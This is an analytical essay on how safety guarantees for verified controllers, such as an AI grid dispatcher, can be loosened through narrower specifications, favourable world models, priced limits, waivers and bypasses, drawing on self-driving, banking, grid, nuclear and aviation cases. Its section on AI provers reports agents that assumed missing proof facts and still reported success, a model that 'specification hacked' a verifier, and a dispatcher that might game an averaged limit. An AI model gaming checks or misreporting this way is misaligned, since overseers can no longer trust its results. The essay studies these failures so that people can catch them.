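Removing even a few environments from *I* can greatly weaken the guarantee. Suppose a type of storm strikes about once in 200 years, and the dispatcher would black out the region in half of such storms. The dispatcher fails verification if *I* includes the storm. Once the storm is deleted, the dispatcher passes at 1 in 10,000, although the storm alone brings a yearly blackout risk of 0.25 per cent, 25 times the tolerance. The deletion is on file, but the certificate still shows 1 in 10,000.

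A narrower *I* can be sound if the system recognises the excluded conditions and hands control to the backup in time. A company that removes the storm from *I* and adds a reliable storm alarm gives up very little safety. An auditor therefore needs to check what the system does in the conditions the company removed.

### A more favourable world model

The operator can also keep the specification and change the assumptions about how the world behaves. Self-driving cars provide an example with simple arithmetic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems. One of their rules gives the smallest safe gap between a car and the car ahead:

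*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / 2*B*

Here *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car is still accelerating at rate *a* while it responds. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the distance the front car travels before it stops. (If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.)

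Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that responds this way whenever the gap becomes too small will never hit the car ahead, as long as the braking assumptions hold and the front car does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked proof that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), *a* is 3 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². The table compares two settings for the rear car.

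| | Cautious setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Response time (*ρ*) | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| Braking the rear car can rely on (*b*) | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Distance covered before braking | 31.5 m | 15.4 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 136.1 m | 82.7 m |
| Front car's braking distance | 56.3 m | 56.3 m |
| Required gap | 111 m | 42 m |
| Lane capacity, with cars 5 m long | about 930 cars an hour | about 2,300 cars an hour |

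The looser setting lets a lane carry about two and a half times as many cars. The same proof covers both settings because the theorem treats *ρ*, *a*, *b* and *B* as symbols and holds for any reasonable values, so an engineer can change a 4 to a 6 without a new proof.

The looser setting may be justified. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a robotic car usually responds faster than a human driver and can brake more effectively, and that the values could vary with road conditions. On a dry motorway, a car with good tyres can brake at 6 m/s². If a wet road allows only 4 m/s², a car that keeps the 42-metre gap could hit the stopped car ahead at about 65 km/h in the worst case. The theorem would still be true, because it covers only cars that can brake at the assumed rate.

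*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) lists other events that break the assumptions, such as brakes that fade, a road that suddenly ices over or a boulder that stops the front car faster than its brakes could. Allowing for every such event would make the car useless. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if *B* were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. They therefore argue that regulators should set the values.

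The main industry standard, IEEE 2846, does not set values for the assumptions a safety model makes about other road users. The engineering association IEEE published it in 2022. For each of several traffic situations, it lists which aspects of other road users' movement a safety model must bound. IEEE (2022) presents these bounds as symbols without values, and explains that the standard has no pass or fail criteria for individual situations. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on finding suitable values. IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, adds that perception errors are out of scope and that the standard does not guarantee overall safety. The group's chairman, Jack Weast, called the standard a "minimum bar and baseline" for governments in Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*.

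When one car follows another, IEEE 2846 requires a bound only on how hard the car ahead might brake. In the example, that bound is *B*, which stayed at 8 m/s². The standard requires no bound on the response time or braking of the company's own car, so a company could cut the gap from 111 to 42 metres without affecting its compliance.

Even for *B*, published values differ widely. IEEE's overview cites a German rule that lets designers assume the car ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s². *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) implements a UN regulation that assumes 7 m/s² for the other car, a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, and braking of up to 6 m/s² for the company's own car. At 30 m/s, changing *B* from 7 to 10 adds 19 metres to the RSS gap. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) criticised draft European rules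 for leaving "harsh braking" undefined, because each manufacturer could then make its own assumption.

An assumption based on real measurements can still be unsafe. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) follows the method of IEEE 2846 and takes its bounds from almost three hours of drone footage of a German university campus. Across 328 cases of one car following another, the hardest braking by the car ahead was about 2 m/s². A company that adopted this figure could cite real data, but it would be assuming that drivers never make an emergency stop.

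A change to one of these values may look like a routine software update. Outsiders can check its effect on cars, because anyone with a camera can measure how closely they follow each other, but the load on a power line is much harder for outsiders to see.

JPMorgan made a similar change in 2012, with very expensive results. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, held a portfolio of credit derivatives so large that one of its traders became known as "the London Whale". The bank limited the portfolio's value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in twenty.

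*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how the bank loosened a risk limit and then changed how it measured the risk. In January 2012, the rising value at risk (VaR) of one credit portfolio pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit for several days. Senior managers approved a temporary increase in the limit, which was in effect a waiver. At the end of the month, the office that ran the portfolio switched to a new VaR model, which cut its measured risk from $132 million to $66 million. This gave the traders room to expand the portfolio, which grew from $51 billion to $157 billion over the quarter. The bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

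Staff ran the new model by copying figures between spreadsheets, and JPMorgan's own inquiry found a formula that divided by a sum instead of an average, which made markets look less volatile than they were. An internal review group had approved the model. The bank recorded the change of model internally, but its April results did not mention it. In May the bank went back to the old model and raised its VaR figure for the quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

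A grid company could weaken a guarantee by changing the model the proof relies on. It could leave the risk tolerance at 1 in 10,000, adopt a model in which lines cool faster or equipment fails less often, and obtain a valid certificate for heavier loading. The simplest way to detect this is to test the same controller under the old and new models. If the estimated risk falls when only the model has changed, somebody should ask for the evidence behind the new model.

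### Limits with a price

Grid operators already use software that finds the cheapest way to meet demand within the limits of each transmission line. Sometimes, such as after a power station fails, no solution satisfies every limit, but the software still has to produce an answer within minutes. Engineers therefore allow it to exceed a limit at a set price. In American electricity markets, this price is called the "transmission constraint penalty factor".

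The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2019) explains how PJM, a large American grid operator, handles overloaded lines. To relieve a line, PJM's software turns some power stations down and others up. If further relief would cost more than a set price, called the penalty factor, the software lets the flow exceed the line's limit. The default factor is $2,000 per megawatt-hour for most lines in the real-time market and $30,000 in the day-ahead market. PJM sets these values high so that the software considers every power station that could physically help.

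In the notation of the earlier grid example, with a penalty factor *π* and an overload of *s* megawatts, the software minimises

*K*(*F* + *s*) + *πs*, with *s* ≥ 0

The software overloads the line when the shadow price of the limit is greater than the penalty, *π*. In the example, the limit is 500 MW and its shadow price is £40 per megawatt-hour, so a penalty of £2,000 keeps the flow within the limit as long as the gas plants can supply the rest. If the company cut the penalty to £30, the software would exceed the limit in all 4,000 hours of the year when the limit binds, while the file would still give the limit as 500 MW.

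Under such a rule, a verifier could correctly certify that an AI dispatcher meets its specification, which would require the flow to stay within 500 MW unless relief costs more than *π*. But the safety of the line would then depend on the price of fuel. Suppose the penalty *π* is £50 per megawatt-hour and the price of power from the gas plants rises from £60 to £80. The shadow price rises from £40 to £60, and the dispatcher starts overloading the line although nobody has changed the specification.

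Until 2019, PJM's software could also change the limit. When relief cost more than the penalty factor, a procedure called "constraint relaxation logic" raised the limit by the amount of the excess flow. The calculation then treated the line as within its limit. PJM told FERC that the resulting prices could understate how severe the shortage was, and FERC allowed it to drop the procedure except in some dealings with neighbouring grids. The procedure affected the market's price calculations and is not evidence that PJM damaged any lines. But a certificate based on the adjusted limit would not have shown that the flow was safe, because the software could raise the limit to match the flow.

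Priced limits can leave a good public record. In a 2018 rule, FERC required every regional grid operator to publish its penalty factors. PJM may still change them temporarily, and must announce changes as soon as practicable. The market's independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, asked for a fixed deadline, but FERC declined to set one. Monitoring Analytics' *2024 annual state of the market report for PJM* (2025) also lists the penalty factors' share of the average real-time price, which was $1.62 of $31.08 per megawatt-hour in 2023 and $3.01 of $33.74 in 2024.

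### Operation outside the proof

A certificate for the grid dispatcher covers only commands that pass through its decision module. Suppose the company later adds a service that pays factories to shift their demand, and then a tool that lets its traders schedule batteries, and both send commands directly to the equipment. The proof about the original dispatcher remains valid, but it may no longer apply to the grid because its world model did not allow for batteries that all start charging at once. The company can still advertise a verified dispatcher while unverified software issues a growing share of the commands.

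Even within verified software, the strength of the proofs can vary greatly. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes a collection of security programs that AI agents wrote and verified under his supervision at a German company. The proof tool confirmed 49,280 conditions. For a few components, such as some encryption functions, the proofs showed that the code computed the right result. For all the communication protocols, they ruled out errors such as reading outside the allowed memory but did not show that the protocol worked correctly. The proofs did not cover the code for network connections or random numbers. Philipp reports these differences component by component, but a buyer who heard only the total number of confirmed conditions could easily assume that all the programs had the strongest kind of proof. That total would also stay the same if the company added more unverified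 code.

The operator can also run the system outside its specification for more hours, either with permission (a waiver) or without it (a bypass, as when factory workers disable the guards on their machines). The certificate stays the same in both cases. In the earlier example, loading the line with an extra 25 MW for 4,000 hours raised the yearly chance of a blackout from 0.01 to 1 per cent. If each of those hours is equally risky, about 40 of them are enough to double the original risk. The true number is probably lower, because a company will want its waivers for cold evenings when the grid is already under strain.

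Each waiver leaves a document, but the certificate is usually a separate document, so somebody has to add up the hours the waivers cover. A bypass may leave no record, and it can happen without anybody's decision if the system lets commands through whenever a check runs late. A more complex model or a smaller computing budget then makes late checks more common and raises the share of unchecked commands. Comparing the commands that reached the equipment with those the decision module approved shows which ones bypassed it.

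### What AI provers change

A more aggressive controller usually needs a new proof. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) show in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* that AI agents are quickly getting better at producing such proofs. They tested agents on CLEVER, a set of 161 tasks. Each task involves writing a formal specification from a plain English description, then writing a program and proving that it meets a reference specification. The agents worked in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The best systems in the original evaluation completed one task. Their agents completed up to 59 under the same criterion, and produced proven programs for up to 92 per cent of the tasks whose reference specifications were sound.

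The weak point was the specifications. Sosso and colleagues found that the human-written reference specification was arguably wrong in 80 of the benchmark's 161 tasks, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. Many were too permissive, for example because they left some cases unconstrained. The tasks are short programming exercises, and a specification for a power grid would have far more places for such errors.

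A rule written in plain English can also be formalized in more than one way. For 105 tasks, Sosso and colleagues asked one agent to write down every acceptable reading of the task description. It produced 290 specifications, and only 15 were provably equivalent to the reference specification. A rule such as "the dispatcher must not cause unreasonable interruptions" would allow many readings too. An operator could use a capable AI prover to test its most profitable controller against each reading, then submit one that the controller satisfies. The regulator would receive a reasonable specification and a correct proof, but might never see the stricter readings that the controller failed.

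AI systems can also exploit a weak specification without being asked to. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a small language model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The model received its full reward when the verifier accepted a program. On tasks it had not trained on, its average reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent of the maximum.

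Tan then read some of the successful programs. In one task, the specification required only that the answer not be negative, so the model's program always returned zero. In another, the specification included a function that calculated the answer, and the model's program called it. Tan calls this "specification hacking". The verifier worked correctly in both cases, but the specifications did not express what the tasks were for. Tan examined only a handful of tasks this way, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from such shortcuts.

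Tan next used another language model to screen a larger collection of tasks, removing those with unfaithful, revealing or trivial specifications. This cut the collection from 2,334 tasks to 1,149. On the remaining tasks, a model trained to answer in one attempt ended with a pass rate of 9.7 per cent. A larger model, trained to use the verifier's error messages over up to four attempts, reached 31.1 per cent. The drop from 58.1 per cent does not measure how much cheating occurred, because the tasks and models differed between the runs, but it does show that a high pass rate means little until somebody has checked the specifications.

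An AI grid dispatcher trained to save money within its specification would face a similar incentive. If the specification limited a line's average load over an hour, training might lead the AI to overload the line for ten minutes and then reduce the load to stay within the average. The specification's history would show no change, because nobody would have relaxed it, and the only sign would be unusual behaviour on the line.

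Philipp's agents also produced errors that the proofs did not catch. One agent swapped two inputs when calculating the keys for a secure connection. Nobody had written a specification for that step, so every proof still succeeded. The connection seemed to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed when the program tried to communicate with independent software. Another error was in an encoder that was correct for the smallest version of an encryption scheme but wrong for the larger ones. Its proofs and the tests for the smallest version succeeded, and only tests of the larger versions revealed the error.

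Some of the agents' behaviour was closer to evasion. When one agent could not complete certain proofs, it set the proof tool to assume the missing facts and then reported success. Philipp noticed this during review and banned it. Agents later excluded sections of code from the proof instead. He could not ban that completely because some code is legitimately left out of the proof, so he relied on instructions and human review.

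*Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that an AI may prove a simplified copy of the software correct, or define a term in a way that makes the theorem trivial. For a nuclear reactor's controller, people also have to decide how much of the reactor's physics to model. A more detailed model permits more specific guarantees, but makes the statement of the theorem longer and harder to review.

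Reviewing specifications is therefore becoming a larger share of the work. Philipp estimates that his method needed 20 to 40 times less human supervision than comparable verification by hand, but the estimate comes from a single comparison with a junior developer. With the proofs automated, he thinks the main task left for people is checking the specification against the published standard.

AI can also help with the review. The agents in the study by Sosso and colleagues found most of the benchmark's errors, often with a counterexample, and Tan used a language model to screen the tasks. A regulator could give the operator's specification to an independent AI and ask for the most harmful behaviour the specification permits. This would work best for finding gaps and permissive definitions. It would be less useful for finding an over-optimistic world model, because the reviewer needs measurements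 from the real grid, and it would not catch commands that never reach the verifier.

### The routes and their traces

| Route | Why the verifier still accepts | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower definition of harm | Fewer outcomes count against the controller | Edit to the specification; outage statistics may hide the effect |
| Larger *p* | The proven bound has a higher ceiling to meet | One changed number; none if the risk grows through shorter terms or smaller districts |
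| Fewer environments | The controller no longer has to pass the hardest cases | Deleted entries; the certificate shows the same *p* |
| More favourable world model | The same controller looks safer in the new model | Model update; lower estimated risk for the same controller |
| Priced limits | Exceeding the limit is allowed above a set cost | Published penalty factors, if a rule requires them; overloads |
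| Unverified features around a verified core | The proof about the core is still true | Commands or code outside the proof |
| More hours in waiver | The certificate does not cover those hours | Separate permits that somebody must add up |
| More hours in bypass | The verifier never receives the commands | Possibly none, apart from gaps between approved and executed commands |
| Exploiting an existing gap | The behaviour meets the specification as written | No edit; unusual behaviour in operation |

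## When does a good safety record justify a looser limit?

Operators often ask openly for a looser limit, and sometimes they are right. Engineers set the first limits on a new system before anyone knows how it behaves, so they assume bad conditions and add a margin. After some years without an accident, the operator cites that record, and the regulator must decide whether the limit was too tight from the start.

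### What excess caution costs

A power line's rating is the most power it can carry while its wires stay below their maximum temperature. FERC's *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022), the American rule known as Order 881, explains that most owners set ratings once, or once a season, using worst-case assumptions such as the hottest weather they expect. The air is usually cooler than that, so the line could safely carry more. The market monitor for MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, estimated that adjusting ratings for temperature would have saved about $66.5 million in 2019 and $49 million in 2020. In June 2025, a FERC commissioner cited a later estimate that MISO's customers had paid an extra half-billion dollars over 2023 and 2024. That figure also includes the cost of not having separate emergency ratings, which let a line carry more power for a short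 time.

Too tight a limit can also be dangerous. If a grid runs short of power on a freezing night, its operators may have to cut off customers while a line still has spare capacity. Tsuchida (2026), in *Ambient-Adjusted Ratings and Dynamic Line Ratings*, mentions that New England's grid operator used temperature-adjusted ratings during a severe winter storm in 2017–18 and increased the flow of power between New England and New York.

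But FERC also found that fixed ratings are sometimes too high, because the weather can be hotter than the owner assumed. A line can run for years under such a rating without an accident.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the grid company has run its AI dispatcher for five years under the 500 MW limit without a blackout, and now applies for 525 MW. If blackouts happen at a constant rate *λ* per hour, the chance of none in *n* hours is e<sup>−*λn*</sup>. It falls to 5 per cent when *λ* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as a 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. Five years are about 43,800 hours, so the bound is roughly 7 blackouts per 100,000 hours, or one every 20 months.

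A longer record helps little. Ten clean years are 90 per cent likely if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, and 99.9 per cent likely if it is 0.01 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally plausible would be only 52 per cent confident in the lower one after those ten years. A clean record would have to last about 300 years to be 20 times more likely under the lower risk than under the higher.

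Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no knowledge at all, the probability that a system will run for a further time *t*, after running for *t*<sub>0</sub> without a failure, is

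*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

After ten clean years, this observer would see only an even chance of another ten, and a 9 per cent chance of a blackout in the next year. Reaching the tolerance of 1 in 10,000 would take 9,999 clean years. Real observers know more than this one about a power grid. Littlewood and Strigini argue that most of the confidence in a very safe system has to come from sources other than its record.

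Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose testers did this. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but a statistical model's estimate of the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the ones that remain rarely cause failures. In data from some large software systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation.

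A record also applies only to the system and conditions that produced it. The grid company has five years of experience at 500 MW and none at 525, because its decision module blocked every command that would have exceeded the limit. A working limit therefore prevents the operator from collecting the most direct evidence for loosening it. Software updates also change the system. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures seems to justify confidence in the repaired program. If the company retrains its AI every few months, the relevant record may be only a few months long.

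The company could pool records from other grids, since thirty similar grids running the same dispatcher for ten years would supply the 300 years. But one storm can hit several grids at once, and a fault in the shared software would affect all of them, so their records are not independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops statistics for such evidence. It also cites earlier work on self-driving cars that identified circumstances in which road testing cannot demonstrate the required safety.

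### What the operator believed beforehand

If the record adds so little, the result depends mainly on what people had reason to believe before it began, and assessors can rarely state those beliefs in full. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the most pessimistic conclusion allowed by the few beliefs an assessor can defend. This prevents dangerously optimistic claims. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to the worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure.

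Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the grid's yearly risk of a blackout is at most 0.01 per cent, but cannot say what the risk is otherwise. The method assigns the remaining 10 per cent of probability to whichever risk makes the forecast worst. After ten years without a blackout, that risk is about 9 per cent a year, which is high enough to worsen the forecast even though ten clean years could plausibly occur at that level.

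| Initial confidence that the yearly risk is at most 0.01% | Clean years | Worst-case chance of a blackout next year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 10% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.4% |
| 90% | 100 | 0.05% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.05% |

Ten years without a blackout lower the forecast risk considerably, but it is still about 40 times the tolerance. Raising the initial confidence from 90 to 99 per cent helps as much as another 90 years without a blackout.

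A proof can provide some of that initial confidence, and the remaining doubt is then mostly about whether the world model is accurate. The company would therefore learn more from measuring how hot its lines get than from counting years without a blackout.

### Near misses

A record without accidents may still include near misses. Suppose that on 20 occasions in ten years, a line nearly overheated and avoided it only because the wind picked up. If weather data suggest that the wind would pick up too late on one such occasion in 50, and that a blackout would follow, then a company that has never had a blackout still faces a yearly risk of about 4 per cent, which is 400 times the tolerance.

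People tend to draw the opposite lesson from such events. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that managers judge a near miss to be a success and so feel safer, even though chance helped to prevent the failure. In one experiment, they showed two groups the same failure data, but only one group also read about near misses. That group chose more risk. A company could make the same mistake by citing its 20 narrow escapes as proof that the line can take the load, much as NASA came to accept damaged seals before it lost the space shuttle Challenger.

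### Relaxations that operators earned

Airlines gained permission to fly twin-engine aircraft on longer routes by measuring engine failures, which happen much more often than crashes. American rules normally kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of a suitable airport in case an engine failed. In 1985, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began letting some of them fly farther from an airport under a closely monitored programme called ETOPS, according to the agency's 2003 account.

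To approve an aircraft type for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport, the FAA requires no more than 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, averaged over 12 months across the world fleet. Unless the rate is 0.02 or lower, the manufacturer must also list corrective actions. The FAA may count experience with other aircraft, but a significant part of that experience must come from the type itself. After approval, the fleet must stay at about 0.02 for routes up to 180 minutes from an airport and 0.01 for longer routes, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile. Defense Daily reported that the fleet's actual rate was 0.01.

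Engine shutdowns are useful evidence because their rate can be used to calculate the risk of losing both engines. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, one of the two engines shuts down on about 1 in 3,000 eight-hour flights. The chance that the other then fails during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000. If the failures are independent, an aircraft loses both engines this way on fewer than 1 in 50 million flights. No airline could confirm that figure by counting crashes, but a fleet flying a million engine-hours a year would have about 20 single shutdowns to count. The calculated risk is proportional to the length of the diversion and to the square of the shutdown rate, so halving the rate allows a diversion four times as long at the same risk.

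The weak point is the assumption that the engines fail independently. Both engines stop if the fuel runs out, and a long diversion brings dangers unrelated to the engines. The FAA's 2007 final rule, *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes*, therefore also addressed fuel exhaustion, cargo fires and loss of cabin pressure.

Aviation authorities took a similar approach when they halved the vertical separation between aircraft at cruising altitude, from 2,000 to 1,000 feet. They set a target level of safety, expressed as a maximum rate of fatal accidents per flight hour, and monitored how accurately aircraft kept to their assigned heights. Collisions are too rare to count, but engineers can use small height errors, which are common, to estimate how often two errors would combine to cause a collision.

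Order 881 applies the same logic to power lines. Owners must recalculate ratings at least hourly from air temperature forecasts and allow for the absence of sunshine at night. The maximum allowed temperature of the wires doesn't change, but Tsuchida reports that these adjustments often add 5 to 15 per cent to a line's capacity. Owners must also share their ratings and methods with the grid operator and the market monitor, and a grid operator can use a temporary alternative rating when safety requires it.

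Temperature-adjusted ratings leave out wind, which can cool a line as much as a drop in air temperature. Tsuchida cites a warning from the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation, that on cool days with little wind, a line with such a rating could run more than 30°C hotter than its operators assume. That heat can weaken the metal and make the line sag. Under the old fixed rating, the cool air would have helped make up for the missing wind, so removing one cautious assumption can expose an error in another.

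Dynamic ratings also account for wind, often using sensors on or near the line. They usually allow even more power, but Great River Energy, a utility in Minnesota, found that they were lower than its old seasonal rating in 2 to 3 per cent of summer hours. Its temperature-adjusted ratings also fell, by an average of 8.8 per cent in the winter of 2024–25, because the weather was warmer than the old ratings assumed. These reductions are reassuring because a method that measures real conditions should sometimes tighten the limit. If every revision favours the operator, the regulator should ask why.

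### A better instrument that was wrong

American nuclear plants tried to recover unused margin by measuring their output more accurately. A reactor's licence limits its thermal power. When operators analyse certain accidents, they normally have to assume that the reactor was running at 102 per cent of that limit, to allow for measurement error. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts a smaller allowance if the operator can show that its instruments are more accurate. For example, a plant with a meter that reduces the error to 0.5 per cent can apply for 1.5 per cent more licensed power (NRC 2007). The highest power the reactor might reach stays about the same, so this is a sound recalibration if the meter works.

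One such meter, Westinghouse's Crossflow, used ultrasound to time eddies in the water flowing to the steam generators. Operators calculated the reactor's power from the flow rate. In 2000 the head of Caldon, a rival manufacturer, told the NRC that he doubted the claimed accuracy of 0.5 per cent, according to published minutes (NRC, 2000). He had a commercial interest in saying so. The NRC approved the meter that year but later found serious problems with it.

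According to NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004), 30 American reactors were using the Crossflow meter. Thirteen of them used it to justify a higher licensed limit, and the NRC reviewed each case. The other 17 kept their old limit and used Crossflow to correct their existing meters, which can read too high as deposits build up. This let them run closer to the limit and required no specific review.

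The trouble appeared at plants that had kept their old limit. *CROSSFLOW* (Lyon, 2006), a draft evaluation by NRC staff, reports that the two reactors at Braidwood in Illinois had been running 1.07 and 1.21 per cent above their licensed power, and the two at nearby Byron 2.62 and 1.88 per cent above theirs. The excess at one Byron reactor was larger than the 2 per cent allowance for measurement error. The plants had exceeded their limits for several years. By June 2007, the meter had led to excess power at six plants, according to NRC's *SRXB Hot Topics* (2007).

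According to Lyon's draft, the errors came from calibration. The manufacturer calibrated the meter in a laboratory with long pipes, where the flow settles into a regular pattern. Pipes in power plants were seldom long enough for this, and in some the water swirled or noise disturbed the signal. Mistakes were also hard to catch. One approved method used a Crossflow meter on one pipe to calibrate a Crossflow meter on another. Other instruments at the plant were less accurate than Crossflow was supposed to be, so a disagreement with them was weak evidence that Crossflow was wrong. The meter's correction factor could drift by about as much as the meter's claimed error before an alarm sounded, and operators could adjust the alarm.

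The NRC judged that the excess power would only slightly worsen the consequences of an accident, because the accident analyses contained other margins. Those margins might not have been there if operators had used similar arguments to reduce them too.

*Power Uprate Lessons Learned* (Alexion, July 2007), an internal NRC email, noted that staff had not seen the problem at plants with approved increases. Case-by-case review may have helped, although 13 reactors are too few to be sure. In September the NRC suspended its approval of the meter for new uses, four years after Byron and Braidwood had reported the problem. It asked existing users to check that their plants complied with their licences, but did not require a reply.

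The Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska returned to its old limit much faster. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the NRC allowed the plant to raise its limit from 1,500 to 1,524 MW in January 2004. After Westinghouse warned of possible errors in the meter, the owner asked to reverse the increase, and the NRC agreed within a week. The plant had not yet used the extra power, so nobody had come to depend on it.

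### A test for recalibration

These cases suggest that a relaxation should meet five conditions before anyone treats it as a recalibration. The table applies them to the grid company's request for 525 MW.

| Condition | What the company should provide | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about rare failures | Line temperatures on hot, still days and a count of near-overloads | Five years without a blackout |
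| An unchanged risk target | A proof at 525 MW with the same tolerance, time horizon, definition of harm and environments | The same tolerance with the worst storms left out |
| Independent review | Raw measurements, for a reviewer who gains nothing from a higher limit | A summary, or sensors that the company checked only against each other |
| Monitoring | Continuous temperature readings, with alarms the company cannot adjust alone | Yearly blackout statistics |
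| A way back | An automatic return to 500 MW if the readings contradict the model | A promise to review the limit in five years |

The first condition seems to require evidence that the company can't collect while it keeps to the 500 MW limit. The company could follow the example of ETOPS, in which the FAA extended the permitted distance in stages and required better engines for the longest routes. It could run the line at 505 MW for a year, on days when the backup controller has plenty of reserve, and compare the measured temperatures with the model's predictions. If they agree, the next step would be 510 MW. This trial can't show directly that blackouts are rare enough, but it can expose a bad model while the excess load is still small.

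The conditions also cost money, because each year of trials and review postpones savings of up to £4 million. If the line has capacity to spare, customers may pay for some of that delay. MISO's customers are in this position because the software needed for temperature-adjusted ratings is late, and FERC has given the operator until the end of 2028 to introduce them. A regulator could reasonably ask for less evidence when a change is small, easy to reverse and unlikely to cause serious harm if it is wrong.

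A society may also decide to accept more blackouts for cheaper power. That can be a legitimate choice, but it changes the risk target. Measurements of the line therefore cannot justify it on their own, and the company should not present it as a technical correction.

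## What happened in other industries when keeping a safety margin cost money?

An operator that applies for a higher limit has to give reasons that a regulator can check. Safety margins can also shrink without any application, through small decisions that each seem reasonable to the people making them. Researchers have explained this in several ways, mostly by working backwards from accidents.

### How margins shrink

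In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) describes companies as operating within three boundaries. A company that spends too much goes bankrupt, one that asks too much of its workers exhausts them, and one that takes too many risks has an accident. Managers push for lower costs, and workers look for easier ways to do the job. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules. Under steady pressure from both managers and workers, these variations add up to a drift towards the accident boundary.

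Hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection, so a person who weakens one sees no effect. How far that person can safely go depends on what other people have done to the other layers. On a power grid, maintenance crews might put off cutting trees near a line, planners might trim the reserve, and the control room might start accepting late checks, each assuming that the others had kept their margins. Rasmussen expects layered protection to decay wherever cost pressure dominates. He also thinks the mistake that triggers an accident explains little, because another mistake would probably have triggered it later.

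Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, emphasize what people learn from success more. After repeated successes, managers and engineers change their beliefs about the chance of failure and get used to conditions that once worried them. They "fine-tune" the system, each time making success a little less likely, until a serious failure occurs. This reasoning is flawed because each success depended on the margin that existed at the time, but people use that success to justify a smaller margin.

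Margins can also shrink without commercial pressure. In 1994, American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. Scott Snook, a former military engineer, attributed the accident to practical drift, "the slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure" (summarised in *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an online guide). In his account, each group adapts its procedures to its own work, and the new habits become legitimate through repetition. This causes trouble when groups have to work together and their habits no longer fit.

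The sociologist Diane Vaughan writes in *System Effects* about the normalization of deviance, her term for how people come to accept departures from a standard as normal. She developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Vaughan argues that the first acceptance sets a precedent. If nothing bad follows, the precedent supports a larger departure, and newcomers learn that this is how the organisation does things.

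### The O-rings before Challenger

Two solid-fuel boosters, built in segments by Morton Thiokol, helped lift the space shuttle off the ground. Two rubber O-rings in each joint kept the hot gas inside, with the second ring as a backup. On 28 January 1986, a joint failed and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to the original design of the joint.

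The designers of the space shuttle's booster joints expected that hot gas would never touch the O-rings that sealed them. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed, so the backup ring might not seal. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Marshall engineers objected again in memos in 1978 and 1979, and the commission that investigated the Challenger accident found no reply to the second. In 1980 NASA classified the joint as having a working backup.

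On the space shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded 0.053 inches of a primary O-ring in one of the joints between booster segments. This was the deepest erosion ever found on a primary O-ring in those joints. Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight or entered it in the problem-tracking system at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center.

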